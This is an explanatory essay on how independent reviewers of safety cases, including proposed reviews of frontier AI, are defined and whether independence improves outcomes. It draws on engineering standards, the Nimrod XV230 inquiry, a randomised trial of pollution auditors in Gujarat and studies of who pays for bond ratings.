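# Independent Reviewers of AI Safety Cases: Conflicts of Interest, Shared Dependencies and Effects on Outcomes

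## What a safety-case review is, and what makes a reviewer independent

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write safety cases, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, buy or license something, and a reviewer normally checks the argument before anyone relies on it. Researchers, governments and developers have recently become interested in applying this practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People tend to trust the review more when the reviewer is independent of the developer, but "independent" has several meanings, and it is not obvious that each one makes the reviewer's judgment more reliable.

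Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Assurance in those industries used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the reader treats the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A list of passed tests is therefore not a safety case unless the developer also explains why those tests and results are enough to show that the system is safe.

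### A small example

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to anyone with a free account. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for roughly this situation. A cut-down version, with an invented defeater, looks like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With free public access, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year | Sub-claims A and B together |
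| Sub-claim A | A model that cannot do certain tasks (the "red lines") cannot cause such an event | Report of a consultation in which experts chose the red lines |
| Sub-claim B | This model cannot do those tasks | Test results, and a report by external red-teamers (people who try to make the model do harm) |
| Defeater against B | The testers used simple prompts, and a determined user with better prompts and tools might get more out of the model | |

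A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The one in the table is a reason to doubt what the developer infers from the test results, not the results themselves. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of defeater from the Goal Structuring Notation, a common diagram format for safety cases. An undercutting defeater, like the one in the table, adds facts that weaken an argument. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. A red-teamer would supply one by getting the chatbot to do one of the forbidden tasks.

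The company could answer the defeater by rerunning the tests with better prompts. It could also leave a margin for later improvements. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software that users build around a model, and requires the developer to write a new safety case once that margin is used up.

### What a reviewer can conclude

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides what to do. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Yu and colleagues summarise a widely used procedure from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, in which reviewers identify the argument, check its form and whether it is complete enough to assess, and only then try to defeat it. In Kelly's account, a certification authority accepts a case that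 has no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence.

A reviewer might conclude that the evidence supports the top claim, that it supports only a narrower one (such as release to vetted customers), that a defeater remains unanswered, or that the file contains too little to tell. Even the most favourable conclusion means only that the reviewer looked for serious flaws and found none, which is weaker than concluding that the system is safe. Its value depends on how good the search was.

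Reviewers vary a great deal in how thoroughly they search a safety case. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers of such a file may drift into commenting on its presentation. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, describes the independent assessment of industrial safety systems such as automatic shutdowns. One or two people typically prepare for a few days, spot-check the main documents, and spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. That may be adequate for a familiar type of plant whose engineers follow a mature standard, but it seems less likely to be adequate for a new kind of system.

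Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and equally hard to review.

### Four kinds of independence

Definitions of independence usually start from IEEE 1012, a standard on checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2004 edition divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts (IEEE, 2005). A later revision also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025). The definitions here follow the 2004 text, but they need some additions for AI.

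Technical independence means that the reviewer did not build the system or write the case, and uses its own methods and evidence. Under the IEEE scheme, reviewers form their own understanding of the problem and bring their own test tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, they may use the developer's, but they generally have to test it first because an error in a shared tool can hide an error in the software.

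A reviewer has managerial independence when the developer does not control its staff or their career prospects, and the reviewer chooses which parts of the system to examine, when, and with what techniques.

Under IEEE's narrow definition, a reviewer is financially independent if someone other than the developer controls the review budget. This prevents the developer from cutting off funding for a review it dislikes. A wider definition suits AI better, requiring that the reviewer's income and assets not depend on the verdict or on the developer's success. An evaluator with a guaranteed budget and shares in the developer would pass the IEEE test but fail the wider one. The shares are a conflict of interest, which is a tie that gives a reviewer a reason to prefer one verdict, whether or not the reviewer acts on it.

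The three-part scheme omits editorial independence, where the reviewer rather than the developer decides which findings to publish. IEEE comes close under managerial independence, which requires that reviewers be free to submit findings without the development group's approval, but those findings go to the program's managers. That may be enough on a defence contract, because the customer is paying for the software and can act on bad news. When an AI company commissions a review of its own model, the public has no similar way to receive the findings, so whoever controls publication determines what outsiders learn.

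A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which concerns US Space Shuttle software, describes a safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director, but it was not financially independent because the program provided part of its funding for this work.

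### Grading independence by danger

Engineers do not demand full independence everywhere. IEEE lists five common arrangements and grades each one:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
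| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, beside the developers, checking mainly that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement for software at the highest of four integrity levels, where an error could cause deaths. IEEE considers the modified arrangement appropriate one level down. Grading independence takes judgment, and experts differ. IEEE rates the modified arrangement as fully independent financially because the reviewers have a separate budget. The National Academies committee pointed out that in this arrangement the reviewers take direction and funding from the same organisation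 as the developers, and concluded that they lack complete technical and managerial independence.

In the IEEE table, "embedded" describes the developer's own employees, but in current AI usage an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with nearly as much access as its staff. This role is closer to the integrated arrangement, provided that the evaluator's own employer keeps control of the budget and schedule.

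IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a simpler scale. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, reproduces the standard's table of who may assess each level. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 function. At SIL 2, a person is allowed but an independent department is preferable. At SIL 3, a department is allowed but an independent organisation is preferable. Only an independent organisation may assess a SIL 4 function.

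An "independent organisation" can be part of the same firm, according to guidance from the standard's publisher reprinted in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. The unit must be skilled in risk assessment and have management and resources separate from those of the main development. A firm without such people may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person.

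Carmakers work under ISO 26262, which labels its levels of independence I0 to I3. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, ties the independence of an assessment to the automotive safety integrity level, a rating of how much risk a function carries. Lawmakers and standards bodies are now writing rules for reviewers of AI, but these are less settled.

### Bias and shared error

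These scales mostly measure how organisationally separate the reviewer is from the team that wrote the safety case. This separation mainly helps with bias, because a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable verdict has less reason to ignore a problem. But people also want a second opinion because a reviewer may notice problems the team missed, which works only to the extent that they don't both miss the same things.

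Two reviewers' errors are statistically independent if one reviewer missing a flaw does not make the other more likely to miss it. If each reviewer misses a certain flaw one time in five and their errors are independent, both miss it one time in twenty-five. If they share a blind spot, both may miss it as often as one time in five, in which case the second review does not improve the chance of catching it.

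A reviewer can have either property without the other. A university chemist with no money in AI and no wish to work in the field might check sub-claim B with the developer's own test questions. She has no interest in the verdict, but if the questions leave out an important task, she will miss it just as the developer did. An engineer at a rival company has an obvious interest in the verdict, but he also has his own tests and a different idea of how models fail, so he may well catch the omission. A sensible board would give less weight to his overall verdict but would still want his list of faults.

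Of the four kinds, technical independence is the closest to error independence. IEEE warns that internal reviewers may overlook errors because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid those errors from the developers. Anyone can check technical independence in advance because it concerns staff and tools, but error independence concerns the results of the review. Reviewers with separate employers and tools may have learned from the same textbooks, and so could still miss the same errors.

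Elsewhere in the standard, IEEE suggests testing reused software against a separately built prototype, because it expects two independent sources to rarely make similar errors. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a version of this assumption in the 1980s.

### What a review can change

A review can have effects at four levels: the argument, the verdict, the decision and the harm that follows. In the chatbot example, the argument changes if the company reads the defeater, runs its tests again and rewrites sub-claim B. The verdict changes if the reviewer then finds that the evidence supports release only to vetted customers, when the company had claimed that public release was safe. The decision changes if the board postpones the public release. The review prevents harm if someone would have used the public version to kill people and now does not.

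A review can have an effect at one level without having one at the next. For example, a developer can fix every gap in its reasoning and still release the same model on the planned date, and a board can read an adverse verdict and still go ahead with the release.

Drafts, reports and minutes record changes to arguments, verdicts and decisions, but almost nothing records prevented harm. Suppose the developer in the example was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the true chance of the event is one in ten thousand per year rather than the limit of one in ten million. The probability of ten years passing without such an event would still be about 99.9 per cent, so a clean record over that decade would hardly help anyone tell a good review from a useless one.

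Researchers also cannot observe the same system in the same years without the review. Lundteigen remarks that success in safety means that nothing bad happens, which makes the investment hard to justify. It also makes the reviewer's contribution hard to measure. Investigators study disasters and can trace a review that failed, but nobody investigates an accident that a reviewer prevented, so the historical record leans towards failures. Pollution is one of the easier harms to study, because factories emit it every day and instruments can measure it.

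Even where a change is visible, independence may not be the cause. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checking had uncovered errors that everyone would otherwise have missed. It also believed that the mere presence of a capable team pushed developers to do better work. This evidence comes from a satisfied customer and includes no comparison group. A capable team from inside the developer might have found the same errors through competence alone.

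### Distance and access

The Air Force also reported that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. Outsiders also start with less knowledge. Yu and colleagues note that people who write safety cases often assume their reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, but most reviewers do not. Internal staff need less time to learn the system and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, but they have to get along with their colleagues. The National Academies committee thought that embedded teams risked "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

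Distance from the developer protects a reviewer's judgment, but the access and expertise a reviewer needs often come from working closely with the developer. The US Navy eased this conflict on its Trident submarine program by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it. The second laboratory had relevant expertise and did not answer to the first. But the Navy was a customer with two competent laboratories of its own, and frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. Buhl and colleagues counted only a handful of private companies that build frontier AI systems, and in 2024 they listed the capacity to review safety cases among the things developers and regulators still had to build. A person who knows these models well enough to challenge a safety case may have worked for one of the companies, or may need its permission to test the model at all.

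## The Nimrod aircraft: an outside reviewer who did not scrutinise the case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, produced in three phases. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team that commissioned the work had written the third. QinetiQ, an outside company acting as independent adviser, had signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

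Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated at the Defence Secretary's request and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary (also reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which is a more direct link between a failed review and particular deaths than investigators can usually draw.

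### The fire

Haddon-Cave (2013) describes the loss of XV230 in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry. The aircraft had just taken on fuel from a tanker. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning and a smoke warning, and six minutes after the first warning a nearby Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that had no automatic extinguisher and nobody could reach in flight.

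The most likely explanation is that fuel overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturers created this danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, the predecessor of BAE Systems, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. All three had been in place for more than ten years when work on the safety case began in 2001.

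### How three organisations accepted the case

BAE listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some hazards, including H73, had both labels, so the two figures can't be added together.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at the handover meetings that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. The MOD project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work and had not read BAE's reports carefully, but both it and QinetiQ signed the work off.

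Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded the possibility of an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", according to a news report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He accepted that it should have been graded higher. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The project team, which took over the unresolved hazards after the handover, nevertheless classified the hazard, H73, as "Tolerable". That classification is a judgment about the whole risk, including how likely the event is, so the earlier grade of "improbable" may have helped to justify it.

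Haddon-Cave reached his conclusion about prevention after the accident, and hazards seem more obvious in hindsight. But BAE had already listed this one, so a reviewer only had to notice that a hazard involving a catastrophic fire had no finished assessment. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about Nimrods could have counted the open items and refused to sign.

### Scoring QinetiQ's independence

QinetiQ looked like a reasonable choice of reviewer because it was a separate company from BAE and had not written the safety case. The table shows how it scores against the kinds of independence set out earlier.

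| Kind | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Strong towards BAE, because the MOD was QinetiQ's customer; weak towards the MOD | QinetiQ depended on a customer that also wrote the third phase |
| Managerial | Separate from BAE | QinetiQ never clarified what its role was, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety advisor to audit the case |
| Technical | Strong, because QinetiQ neither made the aircraft nor wrote the case | Unused: QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports or check its work properly |
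| Editorial | Unclear; QinetiQ's job was to advise its customer | Untested, because QinetiQ signed off the work |
| Error | Nobody can establish this from an organisation chart | Very low, because QinetiQ relied on what BAE told it |

QinetiQ accepted BAE's account without checking it, so it was bound to miss whatever BAE left out, even if it had no bias towards BAE.

QinetiQ's failures were elementary. It did not read the reports, check that BAE had classified risks appropriately, or check that BAE had included evidence that its safety measures worked. QinetiQ therefore did not look for defeaters. A BAE engineer who read the reports would have been better placed to find the gap than QinetiQ was, even with a clear conflict of interest.

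QinetiQ was less independent financially than its separation from BAE suggests. The project team paid it for advice on a safety case that the team was partly writing, so QinetiQ's customer had an interest in finishing. QinetiQ was also being sold. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, the government had created the company in 2001 by splitting up the MOD's research agency, whose job had included giving the ministry independent advice. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) describes a competition for an investor that began in March 2002, before QinetiQ and the MOD had settled the terms of an important long-term agreement.

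A company in that position has a reason not to annoy the ministry, though this is only an inference. Haddon-Cave's executive summary does not mention the sale as a cause of the sign-off, and describes QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant". But he criticises the "triangular" relationship between the MOD, BAE and QinetiQ. We can't tell from Nimrod alone whether a different payer would have made QinetiQ more careful. Researchers later tested the effect of changing the payer on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

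Haddon-Cave documents the pressures on the MOD most fully. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years while repeatedly reorganising. A former senior RAF officer told him that by 2004 people who wanted promotion had to stay on top of their budgets, whereas earlier they had to stay on top of airworthiness. BAE staff rushed their work on the safety case and cut corners. People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became mere paperwork.

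QinetiQ's review gave a favourable verdict without changing the argument, and the MOD kept flying the aircraft. The adviser's signature may have done harm if it made the project team more comfortable about not reading the reports itself, but nobody can tell how the team would have behaved without an adviser.

### How the companies replied

BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined," in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. It had some grounds for saying this. Enemy activity cut short the examination of the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and Haddon-Cave ranked several possible sources of fuel by likelihood. But he had no doubt that the duct was the source of ignition, and the uncertainty about the fuel does not excuse a safety case with so many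 unassessed hazards.

BAE also issued an apology, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. The company accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, but did not address Haddon-Cave's charge that it had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. In November, Campaign Against Arms Trade, which wants to abolish the arms trade, reported a less contrite position from BAE in *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009).

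QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. It then appointed a former High Court judge to oversee its internal investigation and assess how it managed its UK advisory work, according to a company announcement reposted as *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*. The judge was to report to QinetiQ's board.

### Confirmation bias or bad execution?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble has deeper causes than carelessness. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) explains that she studied safety cases after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and came to oppose a regulatory regime based on them. Her first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. She wrote that most of the published safety cases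 she had seen were incorrect.

A developer who has to argue that a system is safe will select evidence that it is safe, and will tend to neglect evidence that it isn't. The regulator then reads a persuasive document and adopts its author's way of thinking instead of challenging it. Leveson's remedy is to prescribe the analysis that the developer must do. In a second message, she argued that a developer who must follow a specific process cannot choose which information the regulator sees.

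Part of the Nimrod story fits her account well. The authors believed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and 30 years of flying seemed to confirm it. Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, include past success among the reasons that safety work goes wrong, because success changes how people perceive risk.

Her account explains QinetiQ's behaviour less well. A one-sided document can only mislead a reviewer who reads it, and a reviewer who read BAE's reports would have seen that many hazards were still open. A prescribed process would probably not have saved the aircraft either. Haddon-Cave warns that complying with long regulations can give people a false sense of security, and the Nimrod safety case failed partly because people treated it as a box-ticking exercise, as they could also have treated a prescribed analysis.

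Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay in execution. Haddon-Cave's finding that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident supports them. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, objects that Leveson gives too much space to Nimrod, a failure of "what was called a safety case regime". It argues that published data, for instance from the North Sea, contradict one of her main claims, and that she does not show that safety cases fail in general. Haddon-Cave (2017) later told a nuclear industry audience that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on one's attitude.

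Supporters of the execution defence can describe any failed safety case as badly executed, so the defence explains little unless they specify beforehand what good execution requires and how often real organisations achieve it. Haddon-Cave's criticism also extended beyond Nimrod to the MOD's whole safety case regime, which he called "ineffective and wasteful". He complained about excessive length, obscure language and audits that looked only at process. If ordinary budgets and deadlines regularly produce safety cases like that, the method is partly to blame.

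Other engineers on the mailing list doubted that safety cases make bias worse. In *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment both in civil aviation and under safety case regimes, and reports seeing no systematic bias among the assessors. These are experienced people's impressions, and bias is hard for insiders to see.

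Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discussed the dispute in *Safety Cases* and found the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also found very little research on whether safety cases work, so neither side has much evidence. The claim in the mailing-list debate that safety cases need strong adversarial review holds under either explanation of Nimrod, and QinetiQ was in a position to provide that review.

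### What changed afterwards

In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the public statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It agreed to create a new structure of duty holders, a new approach to safety cases and a new military airworthiness regulator under a three-star officer. The regulator became the Military Aviation Authority. The changes also covered the MOD's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

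Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write safety cases in-house, so that the people who operated the aircraft would think through the dangers themselves. He wanted the regulator to be thoroughly independent when it set rules, audited and enforced. He also wanted safety cases to be shorter and to be called "Risk Cases". That name does not seem to have lasted, since the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, titles its guidance the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*.

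The manual suggests that progress was slow. The authority's audits found that organisations poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, and that too many cases were stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to the safety claim. The authority commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and universities. In 2016 Niteworks recommended that the authority itself endorse safety cases at key points in a programme and before an aircraft joins the military register. The authority accepted the recommendations and incorporated them where it considered them appropriate. A regulator with its own standing is in a firmer position to endorse a safety case than a contractor whose role nobody has defined.

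The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, also covers the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in its guidance to inspectors.

Haddon-Cave, who had himself recommended creating the new authority, said in 2013 that it had become, or was well on the way to becoming, "a world-class organization in a remarkably short period of time". The authority's audits looked at the quality of safety cases, and there appears to be no published estimate of whether reviewers now catch more hazards or whether fewer people die as a result. Such an estimate would be difficult to make because these accidents are rare and because the MOD changed its regulator, its lines of responsibility and its safety cases at about the same time. Even a clear fall in accidents would therefore not show how much the reviewer's independence had contributed.

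## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment that changed who pays

Nobody can say whether a different payer would have made QinetiQ more careful, because investigators had only one review to examine. Researchers can compare pollution audits because hundreds take place every year. In 2009 four economists began a randomised trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while the rest got auditors they neither chose nor paid. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the new rules passed far fewer violations as compliant, and that the plants then polluted less.

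### The old audits

The Gujarat High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Every plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm each year. The firm's staff visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

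The court's rules were meant to limit conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

Judging by their prices, some auditors were probably doing little work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely read them. Industry then sued to end the audits, arguing that the board was not following up on them, and lost.

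### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
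| Checks on the auditor | Almost none | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. They were certified to audit only a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors. Near the end of the second year, they also re-measured some of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

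The flat fee from a central pool made auditors financially independent of the plant, and random assignment gave them a form of managerial independence, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor it disliked. The re-measurements and the accuracy bonus made it possible to check whether auditors had done their job, but did not make them more independent of the plant.

### What the auditors reported

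Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, with 73 per cent in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors had been making up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

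Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the limit at plants under the old rules, and auditors falsely reported another 29 per cent as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. In the dust readings, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band, compared with the 14 per cent the colleges found there.

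The same auditing firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, which suggests that the new rules did more than attract honest firms. This comparison uses firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. It is less conclusive about the size of the understatement. Auditors under the old rules understated pollution by about 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the new rules reduced this by about 0.21 standard deviations. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the estimated reduction fell to 0.15, and they could not rule out zero.

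### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

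The effect on emissions is much less certain than the effect on reports. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction in emissions runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is only borderline significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also high. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily be due to chance.

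The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were apparently the worst ones, and many of them stayed over the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to cut their pollution, even when auditors reported it honestly.

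The Gujarat trial therefore reached the last of the four levels at which a review can have effects, but only where someone with power was willing to act on the verdict. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, but warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Was independence the cause?

The trial is strong evidence that the package worked, but it cannot isolate the effect of auditor independence, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checking. Random assignment would achieve little if the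 fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

Tentative evidence suggests that checking auditors' work and rewarding accuracy explain much of the improvement in reporting. Reported pollution had been drifting down at plants under the new rules, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no matching jump at the other plants. At plants under the old rules, which still chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported more accurately if their clients in that group had recently had a surprise re-measurement. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

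The state's own reform is another reason not to attribute the whole effect to who pays the auditor. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random, but the plants themselves pay a fixed cost for the audit, according to J-PAL. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. It seems plausible that having the plant pay does little harm when it can't choose the auditor or change the fee, but the trial did not test that arrangement. Proposals to pay AI reviewers from a common pool would likewise adopt only one part of what worked in Gujarat.

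Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India has since extended random assignment to the whole country. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues concede that over a longer period the people who re-measured the pollution might start to collude with the auditors.

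A harder problem in applying the result to AI safety cases is that only parts of a safety case can be checked by repeating a measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare its reading with the auditor's. In the chatbot example, outsiders could likewise rerun the tests behind the sub-claim that the model cannot do certain dangerous tasks. But no instrument measures whether the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year, so nobody can pay a reviewer according to how accurate the overall verdict was.

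The Gujarat auditors also knew how to measure pollution and mostly chose not to do it properly. Better incentives can fix that kind of failure. They would probably have helped with QinetiQ too, since anyone who re-examined a random fifth of its sign-offs would soon have found that it had not read the reports. Incentives help much less when a conscientious reviewer has never thought of the way a model might fail.

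### Bond ratings after 1974

A credit rating is closer to a safety-case verdict, because it is a judgment about the future, in this case whether a borrower will default. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

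*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. According to Jiang and colleagues' own summary, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This pattern is consistent with the fees being the cause, but S&P chose when to switch, so the change was not randomised.

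However, higher ratings are not necessarily worse, because an issuer that has a contract with an agency may show it private information that justifies more optimism. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, re-examined the switch to issuer payment at both agencies and found that the agencies charging issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. He interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Both papers find that ratings rose, but they reach different conclusions about whether users lost anything. Bonsall's test seems more relevant to users because it compares ratings with later outcomes. His results also suggest that a paid relationship can give a reviewer better access, which AI reviewers badly need.

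Later comparisons don't favour either model. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An older study of about 2,000 rating changes by Covitz, at the Federal Reserve, found little sign that conflicts of interest had an important influence on them.

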